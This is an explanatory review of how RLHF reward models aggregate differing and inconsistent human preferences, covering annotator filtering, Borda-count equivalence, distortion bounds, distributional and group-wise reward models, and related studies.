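For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of differently worded requests that they considered equivalent. In 17% of cases, a person's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to one request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other. However, the average ratings for that pair were 80 and 65, so many people may have seen a real difference.

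Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested for *choice blindness*, the failure to notice that someone has switched one's choice. Fifty people chose between pairs of AI answers and explained their choices. On four trials per person, the page asking for an explanation showed the rejected answer as if it were the chosen one. People failed to report the switch 91% of the time. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, and then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate".

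This suggests that many choices between AI answers are lightly held, though it doesn't show that they are arbitrary. The participants saw only one answer on the second page, so they may have forgotten the wording or trusted the website. Some of their explanations still matched the answer they originally chose. Wu didn't test whether they would make the same choice again, which a measure of lasting disagreement needs to do.

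Unstable labels are also hard to notice after training. When Wu flipped 10% of the labels in a standard dataset, the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

### Different readings of the same criterion

Repeating a question doesn't reveal whether people understand it differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of three annotators who each read "helpful" differently, as informative, emotionally supportive or easy to act on. Ben, Carla and Ana, respectively, want these qualities when they ask how to sleep better. Each annotator would choose the same answer again, so the repeat test would count all their disagreement as persistent.

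In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale. When they rated some pairs again after a delay, with the answers in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point. Yet different people agreed only weakly about similarity of meaning (0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Much of their disagreement therefore seems to be lasting, but it probably reflects different ideas of what makes two meanings similar rather than a clash of values.

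Whether this matters depends on whom the annotators are judging for. If Carla is choosing an answer for herself and takes "helpful" to mean comforting, she probably wants comfort, and a personal reward model should learn that. But a paid annotator may be guessing what a typical user would find helpful. Those choices show how the annotator read the instructions and may have little to do with what they would want from an assistant. A reward model personalised to them would preserve a misunderstanding that a clearer question could have prevented.

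Developers can check whether a disagreement is noise by asking annotators separately which answer is more informative, which is more comforting and which they would rather receive. If annotators agree on the first two questions but differ on the third, they want different things. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend interviews, and statistical tests to detect questions that work differently in different groups.

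### What happens when developers remove inconsistent annotators

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of the requests in PluriHarms. The more consistent half of the annotators also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency biases the data toward leniency.

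PluriHarms measures inconsistency by how much a person's ratings vary among requests with the same theme, such as harm to children. It divides this variation by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the ratings varied about as much within the theme as in the random sets. No one rated the same request twice, so the measure can't show whether people would reverse their ratings.

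But Li and colleagues built the dataset to run from harmless requests to clearly harmful ones. Suppose one person gives harm ratings of 5 to a question about storing medicines safely and 95 to one about poisoning someone, while another gives both 90 because both involve poison. The measure would tend to label the careful reader inconsistent and the other consistent. It would tend to favour people who rate everything in an alarming category as harmful, which could explain why the "consistent" half gave higher ratings.

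The 18.6% is also difficult to reconstruct. The simulation repeatedly drew five annotators and took their majority verdict, counting a rating above 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 requests (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. Together these make 28 requests, or 18.7%, so the published figure may combine them. Either way, the filter removed half of the annotators rather than a few unreliable ones. The researchers also didn't test removing a random half, although doing so would change some borderline verdicts too.

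Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model, but they show that a filter can change the verdicts substantially, which is a reason to be careful about whom it removes.

Even a proper retest would flag careful people as well as careless ones. Someone with a real but slight preference, who picks A 60% of the time, reverses on 48% of repeats, compared with 50% for someone clicking at random. Telling the two apart by how often they reverse would take more than 2,000 repeats. A strict filter would therefore remove people who are truly ambivalent, and would be especially likely to remove anyone who happened to receive the difficult comparisons.

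Filters that look for unusual answers can harm minority users more directly. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three common methods on two datasets with known spammers (people who answer without doing the task). One dataset had 123 people judging harmful language, 19 of them spammers, and the other had 207 people answering a survey, 40 of them spammers. The methods often removed genuine annotators who disagreed with the rest. They worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of people. Beyond that, the average answers moved away from those of the genuine annotators, and on the survey no method identified spammers more accurately than assuming there were none.

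Most of the spammers' answers looked like everyone else's. The spammers who stood out were usually less random than genuine annotators, because they kept giving the same answer. Consistency checks can also miss them, since a person who answers "no" to everything never contradicts themselves.

Judging people against their own earlier answers is still fairer to minorities than judging them against the majority. *ARTICLE* (2024) proposes doing this for subjective tasks, so that people with unusual but coherent views stay in the data. If Greta consistently prefers an answer that most people dislike, a filter based on self-consistency will keep her, but one based on agreement with others may remove her.

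Repeats are probably more useful for measuring a whole dataset than for deciding which annotators to remove. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that adding 500 repeats to a $5,000 job of 10,000 judgements would cost another $250. If those repeats came from many different annotators, they would measure a reversal rate of 32% to within about 4 percentage points, which is precise enough to show whether a dataset contains much persistent disagreement. With the 15 to 20 repeats per person that they recommend, each annotator's rate would be uncertain by about 20 points either way, so it would be safer to give a noisy person's answers less weight than to delete them.

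## What a pooled reward model learns from people who differ

A pooled reward model gives each answer a single score, even when people strongly disagree about it. Fitting the model combines their preferences into that score, and developers rarely choose how. The Bradley–Terry formula determines the method, which is the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that influences people's choices but isn't part of the reward model's input. In a pooled model, the chooser's identity is always hidden context. An annotator's instructions are also hidden context if the dataset mixes several sets of instructions without recording which applied.

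### Ranking by Borda count

The *Borda count* of an answer is its average chance of beating another answer:

BC(a) = average over all answers c of P(a chosen over c)

Here P is the share of people who choose a, and an answer counts as beating itself half the time. In an election, this amounts to giving a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks lower. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled Bradley–Terry model ranks answers in this order. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

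It starts from the loss that fitting minimises. Raising r(a) slightly changes the loss in proportion to the model's predicted chance that a beats c, minus the share of people who really chose a over c, added up over every other answer c. At the best fit this sum is zero:

Σ [σ(r(a) − r(c)) − P(a chosen over c)] = 0

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. The model may be wrong about any single contest, but the wins it predicts for an answer, added over all opponents, must equal the wins that answer really had.

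Suppose that a has a higher Borda count than b. The model's predicted totals equal the real ones, so a's predicted total is also higher than b's. Because σ is increasing, if a's reward were no higher than b's, the model would predict that a does no better than b against any opponent, and a's predicted total would be no higher than b's. So a must have the higher reward.

With only two answers, the Borda count comes down to a majority vote. With three or more, it can depart from both the majority and the average benefit, as an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows:

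| Answer | What it is worth | Average benefit | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 to 60% of people, 0 to the rest | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 to 90% of people, 1 to the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 to everyone | 2.0 | 0.33 |

The 10% who get little from B are among those who get nothing from A. A has by far the highest average benefit, and 60% of people prefer it to either B or C. The pooled model still ranks B first, because 90% of people prefer B to C, while only 60% prefer A to C. If developers had never shown anyone C, the model would have ranked A first.

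People can also exploit this rule. If the 60% who like A claimed to prefer C to B, B's Borda count would fall to 0.40 and C's would rise to 0.53, so A would rank first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

### The college-aid example

Siththaranjan and colleagues also imagine a company that trains an assistant for college applicants on its customers' feedback. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers are well off and would rather read something else, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less, which hurts the students who depend on it. They suggest that 80% of users might be high-income but don't put numbers on the benefits. Invented ones show how the mistake arises:

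| Users | Share | Worth of grant information | Worth of other content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-income | 80% | 0.9 | 1 |
| Lower-income | 20% | 10 | 0 |
| Average | | 2.72 | 0.80 |

If everyone picks whatever is worth more to them, the other content wins by 80 to 20. The Bradley–Terry model then fits a reward gap of ln(80/20), or about 1.39, in favour of the other content, but the true average gap is 1.92 in favour of the grant. The fitted gap would stay the same with a million more customers in the same proportions, or if the grant's worth to lower-income students rose from 10 to 10,000.

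The result depends on people choosing consistently. If they instead follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a rationality parameter β of 1, higher-income users, who barely care, pick the other content only 52% of the time, while lower-income users still pick the grant almost every time. The grant then wins 58% of comparisons, and the pooled model gets the order right. Within-person noise, usually a nuisance, is the only sign here of how little the majority has at stake. The model gets the order wrong only if higher-income users pick the other content more than 62.5% of the time.

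Noise doesn't always let a minority with stronger preferences outvote the majority. In the earlier example where 70% of people prefer A by a gap of 1 and 30% prefer B by a gap of 3, A gets 53% of the votes although B has the higher average reward. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) point out that such a majority wins however strongly the minority feels. If the minority's gap were 300, A would still get 51%.

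They also show that when rewards are linear in an answer's features and the differences between answers follow a normal distribution, the pooled model's preferences are a weighted average of individual ones. A person's weight is the average of p(1 − p) across pairs of answers, where p is their chance of picking one of the two. For a single pair, p(1 − p) is 0.25 if the person picks at 50–50, about 0.11 at 88–12, and about 0.01 at 99–1.

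Aouad and colleagues' conclusion that the people who care most are ignored in the limit seems too strong. A person's influence is their weight multiplied by the strength of their preference, and under their assumptions the weight shrinks only in inverse proportion to that strength. Influence therefore levels off as preferences get stronger, instead of disappearing.

### Comparing benefits between people

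Calling the grant the better answer assumes that a benefit of 10 to one student outweighs a loss of 0.1 to each of four others. This puts different people's benefits on one scale, which choices alone can't justify. If lower-income students valued the grant at 0.1 instead of 10 and always picked what they preferred, they would make the same choices. The averages would then be 0.74 for the grant and 0.80 for the other content, and the pooled model would be right. We believe the larger figure because we know what it means to be unable to pay for college, and that knowledge isn't in the data.

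We can use noisy choices to compare how strongly people care only if β is the same for everyone. In that case, a person who picks more consistently must care more. If some people are just more careful, the pooled model gives too much weight to them and too little to someone like Elif, whose choices are muted.

Numerical ratings don't necessarily avoid the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting a model to people's actual benefits by least squares recovers the average benefit, but ratings are an imperfect measure of those benefits. On a slider from 0 to 100, a student for whom the grant decides everything can't give it 1,000, and two people may mean different things by 80.

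Someone who rejects all such comparisons between people can still object to the pooled model, because it ranks the answers wrongly for every lower-income student by that student's own standards.

### Why the average can't be recovered

A better way of fitting the same votes would not solve the problem in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two populations. In both, answer A is worth 0 to everyone. In the first, answer B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, for an average of 1. In the second, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, for an average of −1. If everyone votes for the answer they prefer, both populations split 50–50. Any method that uses only the votes must rank A and B the same way in both populations, so in at least one it is wrong about which answer has the higher average.

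In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) extend the proof to noisy choices, including those that follow the Bradley–Terry formula. They show that no method can reliably learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons. They also prove that a broad class of estimators, including most practical ones, can't recover how much the reward gap varies between people.

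They also show that the pooled ranking depends on which answers developers include. Suppose there are two equally common types of user. Answer A is worth 6 to one type and 3 to the other, while B is worth 1 and 9. B has the higher average, 5 to 4.5, and the pooled model correctly ranks it first. Now add an answer C that is worth 2 to everyone. A usually beats C with both types, but B usually loses to C with the type that dislikes B. A's Borda count becomes 0.62 and B's 0.55, so the pooled model now ranks A above B.

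Changing how often each answer appears can have the same effect. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys and calculated Borda counts under different mixes of options. Some mix changed the ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the winner for 136. The options were survey responses such as "very likely", not things a person receives, so the figures are weak evidence of how often this happens with AI answers. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) adds that the link with the Borda count may fail if some pairs of candidates are compared more often than others.

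### Distortion

No method can always find the best answer, and *distortion* measures how far short its choice falls. It is the highest average benefit that any single way of answering could give people, divided by the average benefit that the trained model gives them. A value of 1 means the model does as well as possible. In the college-aid example with consistent choosers, distortion is 2.72/0.80, or 3.4. A method's distortion is the highest value it can produce in any population.

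Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated bounds for it. They assume that every benefit lies between 0 and 1, that each person chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula with the same β, and that there are unlimited people. If each person gives only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

For large β this is about β/2. Without a penalty for drifting from the original model, the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of this expression, and it grows at least as fast as β. The formulas give these values:

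| β | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Unavoidable distortion | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

When people choose noisily, pooling loses little. The logistic curve is almost straight over a short range, so a preference twice as strong shifts the votes almost twice as much. When people choose consistently, the curve flattens and their votes no longer reflect how strong their preferences are.

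The proof of the unavoidable part resembles the college-aid example. A small minority values one special answer at 1 and everything else at 0. The majority gets nothing from the special answer and a tiny benefit from each of the others. Gölz and colleagues choose the group sizes so that the votes on every pair of answers split 50–50. When β is 5, the special answer has about 2.5 times the average benefit of any other, but nobody can tell from the votes which answer it is.

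*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the lowest possible distortion. It uses no reward scores and looks for a mixture of answers, each given with some probability, that no other mixture would beat on average in head-to-head votes. In the example with answers worth 6.0, 2.8 and 2.0 on average, it would always give A, the correct answer. But everyone gets the same mixture, and it would still leave out the grant if 80% of people voted against it.

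Ordinary RLHF does much worse when the drift penalty matters. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three answers in which a large majority likes C best, A a little and B not at all, while a tiny minority likes only B. Almost all the comparisons are between C and either A or B. The minority's votes make B win slightly more of these than A does, so B gets the higher reward. If the original model hardly ever produces C, the penalty stops the trained model from switching to it, and training favours B over A although A is far better on average. The distortion in such cases grows exponentially with β, and it is unbounded for some ways of choosing the pairs.

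These are worst cases, and distortion may be much lower in real populations. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) simulated one comparison from each person who had rated four coffees. With Nash learning, the group that fared worst had an average distortion of 1.28. Choosing coffees by group reduced this to 1.08.

### The sign estimator

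One way around the impossibility is to assume, as Aouad and colleagues do, that people differ symmetrically from the average, so that for everyone who values an answer more than average, someone else values it less by the same amount. Votes between two answers with the same average reward then split evenly. Raising one answer's average raises its share of the votes, so the majority always favours the answer with the higher average.

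The *sign estimator* uses this by changing the loss. It looks for rewards that put the fewest picks in the wrong order, instead of adding up −ln P for every pick. Aouad and colleagues tested it on simulated people modelled on real users, without requiring symmetry. The angle between the estimated and true average preferences fell from 63° to 41°, and the share of pairs ranked differently from the true average fell from 12% to 8%.

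The method recovers only the order of the rewards or, for linear rewards, their direction, and not the size of the gaps between them. It also needs more data, because its proven error bound shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons. Halving that bound takes about eight times as much data, compared with about four times in ordinary estimation. More importantly, the symmetry assumption rules out cases where a few people have very strong needs. The sign estimator would correctly rank A above B and C in the three-answer example, but in the college-aid example it would follow the 80% and leave out the grant.

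### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of rewards for each answer, an approach they call *distributional preference learning*. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer. The chance that A beats B is then

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide range suggests that hidden context affects how people judge the answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues' models for flagging divisive pairs use the same idea.

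Siththaranjan and colleagues tested an ordinary pooled reward model using a dataset in which annotators had judged some pairs of replies by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite criterion, so that a reward model couldn't infer the criterion from the question. The pooled model then scored 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into harmful output. It scored the harmful reply higher than the safe one in 25.1% of the pairs.

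A distributional model did worse with its mean scores, at 32.1% for the version with ten reward levels. Using the 1st percentile of each reply's estimated score range instead lowered the rate to 13.4%. Accuracy in judging ordinary helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the pooled model. The improvement therefore came from using the estimated ranges to be cautious about contested replies.

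A cautious developer could remove exactly what a minority user wants, because an answer that a few people need and many dislike also has a wide range. Shirali and colleagues' result about variation implies that the ranges also depend partly on the model's assumptions. The formula treats the values of A and B as independent draws, although the same person judges both.

### Protecting the worst-off group

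Another proposal is to train the AI for the worst-off group instead of the average. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) describes the usual form, MaxMin-RLHF, in which developers fit a reward model to each group and train the AI to raise the reward of whichever group has the lowest. Developers need to know the groups to do this, and the method works less well when the worst-off group supplies little of the data.

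Adding a constant to all of one group's rewards doesn't change that group's choices, but it can change which group looks worst off. In the college-aid example, the lowest group reward is 0.9 with the grant and 0 without it, so max-min chooses the grant. If we add 100 to both of the lower-income group's rewards, the lowest reward becomes 0.9 with the grant and 1 without it, so max-min chooses the content without the grant. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards avoid this problem.

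Developers can fix the zero point by convention. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) measures how much better off a person is than if the AI chose between two options at random. On this scale, always mentioning the grant gives each lower-income student 5 and each higher-income user −0.05. Under strict max-min, the AI would mention it exactly half the time. Everyone would then get 0, so lower-income students would each miss out on a gain of 5 to spare higher-income users a loss of 0.05 each.

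A less extreme rule maximises the average while keeping everyone above a chosen floor. With a floor of −0.05, the assistant could always mention the grant. Wojtowicz and colleagues tried such floors on the preferences of 2,387 annotators from Community Alignment. Some people were worse off than with random choices under pooled RLHF, and even when the researchers maximised the average directly. The floors prevented this but lowered the average, and accommodating a small number of people caused most of the drop. The researchers represented each person's preferences with 15 numbers estimated from that person's choices, so errors in those estimates probably account for some of the extreme cases.

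### Collecting more from each person

The impossibility results apply to anonymous votes, so developers can also avoid them by collecting better data, such as Aiyer and Shao's repeated comparisons. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the time people take to choose, assuming that they decide faster when their preference is stronger. This can give an unbiased estimate of the average reward only if the assumption holds, and a slow reader could easily be mistaken for an indifferent one.

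Shirali and colleagues describe a method that uses unanimous votes. If n people each compare A with B by the Bradley–Terry formula, the odds that all of them pick A rather than all picking B are

exp(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

where d is each person's reward gap. The exponent is n times the average gap, which is what the developer wants. For four higher-income users and one lower-income user, it is 4 × (−0.1) + 10 = 9.6 in favour of the grant.

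The drawback is that developers must discard every split vote. Those five people would agree only about 5% of the time, so developers would discard about 95% of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of user, any loss that trains the language model directly on such votes must discard the splits to find the best policy. Developers who want to use all the data have to fit a reward model to each type of user and average the results.

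### When pooling is harmless

For two answers, the pooled reward gap approaches

g = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the average across people of σ(βᵢdᵢ)

Here dᵢ is person i's reward gap between A and B, and βᵢ is their rationality parameter. More data from the same population don't change g. The pooled model ranks the pair wrongly for person i if g and dᵢ have opposite signs. It ranks the pair wrongly for the population if g and the average dᵢ have opposite signs. Either error can occur without the other.

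Pooling preserves the order of the answers if everyone ranks them the same way. With two answers, everyone's gap has the same sign, so g has that sign too, however much people differ in strength or consistency. With more than two, if everyone prefers A to B, each person is more likely to pick A than B against any third answer, so A has the higher Borda count. Elif's muted choices shrink the fitted gaps without reordering the answers. The size of the gaps still matters a little, because training weighs them against the drift penalty.

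When people disagree, a pooled reward model can still get the average right if the side with more votes also has more at stake. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that, on questions about allocating kidneys and donated food, people differed mostly in how strongly they felt. In the Community Alignment dataset and in dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, they also differed in which option they preferred. A pooled model is therefore more likely to get individuals' preferences wrong on questions like these than on the allocation questions.

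Independent noise is also harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled ranking matches the average ranking if people's departures from the average are independent across answers and have the same distribution for each. Passing moods and slips of attention may come close to meeting these conditions. The college-aid example doesn't, because the benefit of the grant varies far more from person to person than that of the other content. Even a correct average ranking will be wrong for some people if the departures are lasting tastes rather than noise.

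### When pooling misreads someone systematically

Greta's case requires only that most people have the opposite taste to hers. Suppose 90% of people prefer A by a gap of 2, and Greta and the other 10% prefer B by a gap of 2. With β at 1, A gets 80% of the votes and the pooled gap approaches 1.4 in favour of A. This ranks A and B correctly for the population, but it differs from Greta's own gap by 3.4, and more data won't bring it closer.

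When a few people have strong needs, as in the college-aid example, the model can also be wrong about the average. Equal data from every person wouldn't help, because four others with a mild preference would still outvote each lower-income student.

Bodily signals can cause a further error because people may respond in opposite directions. Suppose 20% of people are like Femi, whose heart slows by 4 beats a minute for each unit of value, while everyone else's speeds up by 4. The average response is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 4 = 2.4 beats a minute. A pooled rule would therefore treat a faster heart as approval and read Femi's feelings backwards, no matter how many people's recordings it used. If the population split evenly, the average response would be zero. Developers might then discard the signal as useless, although it would be perfectly informative if they knew which way each person's heart rate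 responded.

This may not hurt Femi much if his taste is ordinary, because other people's signals still lead the model to the answers he likes. The risk is greater for people who have both reversed signals and unusual needs. If lower-income students' hearts slowed when they read about the grant, a pooled rule would count that 20% of students as preferring the other content, so an 80–20 split would look unanimous.

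## Calibration per group

In the college-aid example, fitting one reward model to lower-income users and another to everyone else would give both groups the ranking they want, however small the lower-income group is. This works because income determines who needs the grant. Per-group calibration depends on finding groups whose members want the same thing. Developers can define the groups in advance, for example by country, age or income, or look for them in the feedback.

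### How much demographics explain

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, examined ten datasets in which people judged texts, mostly social media posts, for qualities such as toxicity or irony. They predicted each judgement from the rater's characteristics, after allowing for differences between texts. The characteristics explained 0.5% to 10.6% of the total variance. By comparison, characteristics that included attitudes and habits explained 72% of the variance in how Americans said they voted for president in 2012.

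Much of the total variance in the ten datasets comes from differences between texts, not disagreement between raters. If we leave those differences out, the raters' characteristics explain about 1% to 15% of the remaining variance, and part of the rest is within-person noise. The regression also gives each group one fixed effect, so it can detect a difference in baseline, such as a group that rates everything higher, but not a difference in taste, such as a group that likes religious answers more and secular answers less.

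Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, used a model that could learn such tastes. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 Americans rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment, then trained a language model, built like a reward model, to predict each person's ratings. One version received only the text. Others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both.

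When the model predicted how annotators from its training data would rate new texts, their demographics improved the predictions a little and their ID numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID numbers made no real difference. For annotators who weren't in the training data, demographics barely improved on the text alone, although they should be most useful there because the model has no other information about a new person.

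The small gain for familiar annotators came mostly from people whose combination of characteristics was unique in the data, which made the description work as another ID number. The model showed no consistent gain for annotators who shared a profile with many others, so it had apparently learned very little about how demographics relate to ratings.

In these tasks, people judge how a text comes across, and their background may affect that less than it affects what they want from an AI. Nationality could also matter more than the four characteristics in the study, but effects found in one sample of a country may not appear in the next. *Who and What?* (2026) divided the annotators of D3CODE, a cross-cultural dataset on offensive language, into two halves and analysed each separately. The only characteristic that had an effect by itself in both halves was a moral value, the importance a person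 places on care. A link between abusive words and the ratings of Egyptian annotators appeared in only one half.

### The ecological fallacy

The *ecological fallacy* is the mistake of inferring what individuals are like from the average of their group. Suppose that in one country 70% of people rate formal answers at 50 out of 100 and the other 30% rate them at 90, while in a second country everyone rates them at 55. The first country likes formal answers more on average, at 62 to 55, but 70% of its people like them less than anyone in the second country does. A reward model that gave formal answers the first country's average would overestimate how much most people there like them.

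In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested whether knowing people's demographic groups helps to predict their individual judgements. Their model predicted whether each of 5,002 annotators would call a comment toxic, using a separate output layer for each person. They added layers shared by people of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation, then repeated the experiment after randomly shuffling people between groups. Predictions were no better with the real groups than with the shuffled ones. For women, the prediction score out of 100 was 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with shuffled groups.

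The model already had about 22 judgements from each person, so the experiment shows only that these groups add little to individual data. Orlikowski and colleagues accept that a group average can still be a useful first guess. How useful it is depends on how strongly each group prefers one answer. Suppose two groups of equal size split 60–40 on a pair of answers, in opposite directions. A pooled model scores the answers equally, so it has to guess and is right for half of the people. Separate group models are right for 60% but still rank the wrong answer first for the other 40%.

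### Describing a group instead of asking it

Developers sometimes skip collecting a group's feedback and instead ask a language model to judge as a member of the group would. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) compared the ratings of 23 open models with those of human annotators, with and without a demographic profile in the prompt. Without a profile, the models matched White and college-educated annotators best, so ratings made without one aren't demographically neutral.

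Adding a profile made things worse for several groups. The table compares how far a group's real ratings were from the overall average with how far the profile moved the ratings from instruction-tuned models, the kind people use as assistants. Ratings run from 0 to 1.

| Task and group | Group's real difference | Shift caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black annotators | +0.052 | +0.080 |
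| Offensiveness, women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Politeness, Asian annotators | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The models' ratings exaggerated a real difference in the first case, showed a difference that did not exist in the second, and reversed a difference in the third. Giving the models the profile of a Black annotator moved their offensiveness ratings further from those of real Black annotators, by the equivalent of 0.3 points on the five-point scale.

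Occhipinti and colleagues found that a profile mostly raised the models' ratings, whichever group it named. This improved the match with annotators on politeness, which the models had underrated for every group, and worsened it on offensiveness. An average over all groups would have hidden the problem, because gains for White annotators and men offset the losses for others. Before instruction tuning, language models' ratings moved closer to those of every group, so the stereotyping may come from later training. A reward model fitted to real members' feedback avoids this error, although using it to infer an individual's preferences from their group can still be an ecological fallacy.

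### Mixture models and routing

Developers who don't know the relevant groups can try to infer them with a *mixture model*, which assumes that each pick comes from one of K hidden groups, each with its own rewards:

P(A chosen over B) = w₁σ(r₁(A) − r₁(B)) + … + w_Kσ(r_K(A) − r_K(B))

Here r_k is the reward model of group k, w_k is that group's weight, and σ is the logistic function. The weights add up to 1.

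Suppose half of all users choose like Ana and half like Ben, each picking the reply they prefer 88% of the time. The pooled model predicts 50%, which gives an average loss of 0.69 per pick, the same as guessing. A model given each person's group averages 0.37. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove in *MiCRo* that a pooled model always has some extra loss, which grows with the differences between groups and the size of the smallest one. But a mixture model that weights the groups equally also predicts 50% on this pair, so fitting separate rewards helps only if the model can infer which ones apply to the person asking.

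MiCRo has two stages. In the first, the researchers freeze an existing reward model and add several small output layers, or *heads*, each of which gives its own score. A small network called a *router* sets the weights on the heads based on the question. The researchers train the heads and the router together on ordinary preference data, with a penalty for relying too much on one head. They don't specify what any head should represent.

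The second stage teaches the router to use *context*, such as a note that the user values humour. It needs only about 50 labelled picks for each criterion. For each pick, the algorithm calculates how well every head predicted it and adjusts the weights:

new w_k ∝ old w_k × exp(−L_k/τ)

where L_k is the loss of head k on that pick and τ controls how fast the weights change. The router then learns to produce the new weights from the question and the context, while the heads stay as they are.

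In an example with τ set to 1, one head has learned Ana's preference, another has learned Ben's, and both start with equal weight. If a user picks the short reply, the weight on Ana's head rises from 50% to 88%. A second short pick raises it to 98%.

Shen and colleagues tested MiCRo on HelpSteer2 and on RPR, a dataset in which each comparison has a stated criterion, such as clarity or storytelling. MiCRo predicted 78.3% of choices on HelpSteer2, compared with 76.3% for a single reward model, and 82.2% on RPR, compared with 65.9%. When the researchers trained both models on a large general dataset instead, MiCRo's advantage on RPR shrank to 1.1 percentage points (81.1% compared with 80.0%).

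The hidden groups in these tests were criteria, not people. The researchers turned ratings on each criterion into choices between two answers, excluded pairs on which all the criteria agreed from the training data, and told the router which criterion applied. The results show that the heads can separate mixed criteria and that a router can choose between the heads when someone states what they want. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that real users often don't state this. They also warn that a head may have learned a harmful preference, and suggest testing each head on safety data and switching off any that favour harmful answers.

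### Do real people form groups?

Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, looked for groups among 21 annotators who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. Their model learned 16 numbers describing each annotator, which they used to divide the annotators into two clusters. The clusters' reward models correctly predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices, compared with 52.1% for a pooled model. All three results are so close to guessing that the experiment gives little evidence about whether the clusters are real.

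*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026), a larger study, uses groups that people chose to join. Lin and Wei argue that communities are a practical compromise, because individuals provide too little data and a model for each person costs too much. They used posts and votes from 6,919 Reddit communities to test whether language models could tell which of about four comments a community liked best. The most accurate of the 17 models was right 40% of the time, and accuracy was lower for communities with fewer subscribers.

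Members of the same community also disagreed with each other. On average, the estimated votes were spread about as widely as if three comments had been equally popular. The exact figure isn't very meaningful, because the researchers deliberately chose comments that differed in tone and popularity and had to estimate the votes from net scores. Still, many members would disagree with a single reward model for their community.

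### Training for minority groups

Giving a reward model information about each user doesn't guarantee that it will learn unusual preferences. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) found that personalised reward models were less accurate for people whose preferences were rare in the training data. Each pick has the same influence on training, so common preferences dominate.

Their remedy starts with a personalised model trained on everyone. They continue training a copy on each minority group's data, which produces a specialist for that group. They then train one final model on everyone's picks. It learns from the picks themselves and also learns to reproduce the reward gap that the specialist for the person's group gives each pair, or that the original model gives if the person is in the majority. The final model needs the user's identity and some past choices, but no group label.

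The researchers tested this on simulated users. In Personal-LLM, 100 users weighted the scores of ten existing reward models differently, and the minority was the 15% whose choices agreed least with those of the other users. In DSP, 500 users each preferred one of five writing styles. One style was preferred by 60% of users, another by 25%, and each of the three minority styles by 5%. The table gives the percentage of users' choices that each model predicted correctly.

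| Model | Personal-LLM minority | Personal-LLM majority | DSP minority | DSP majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| Personalised | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| Personalised, extra weight on minority | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
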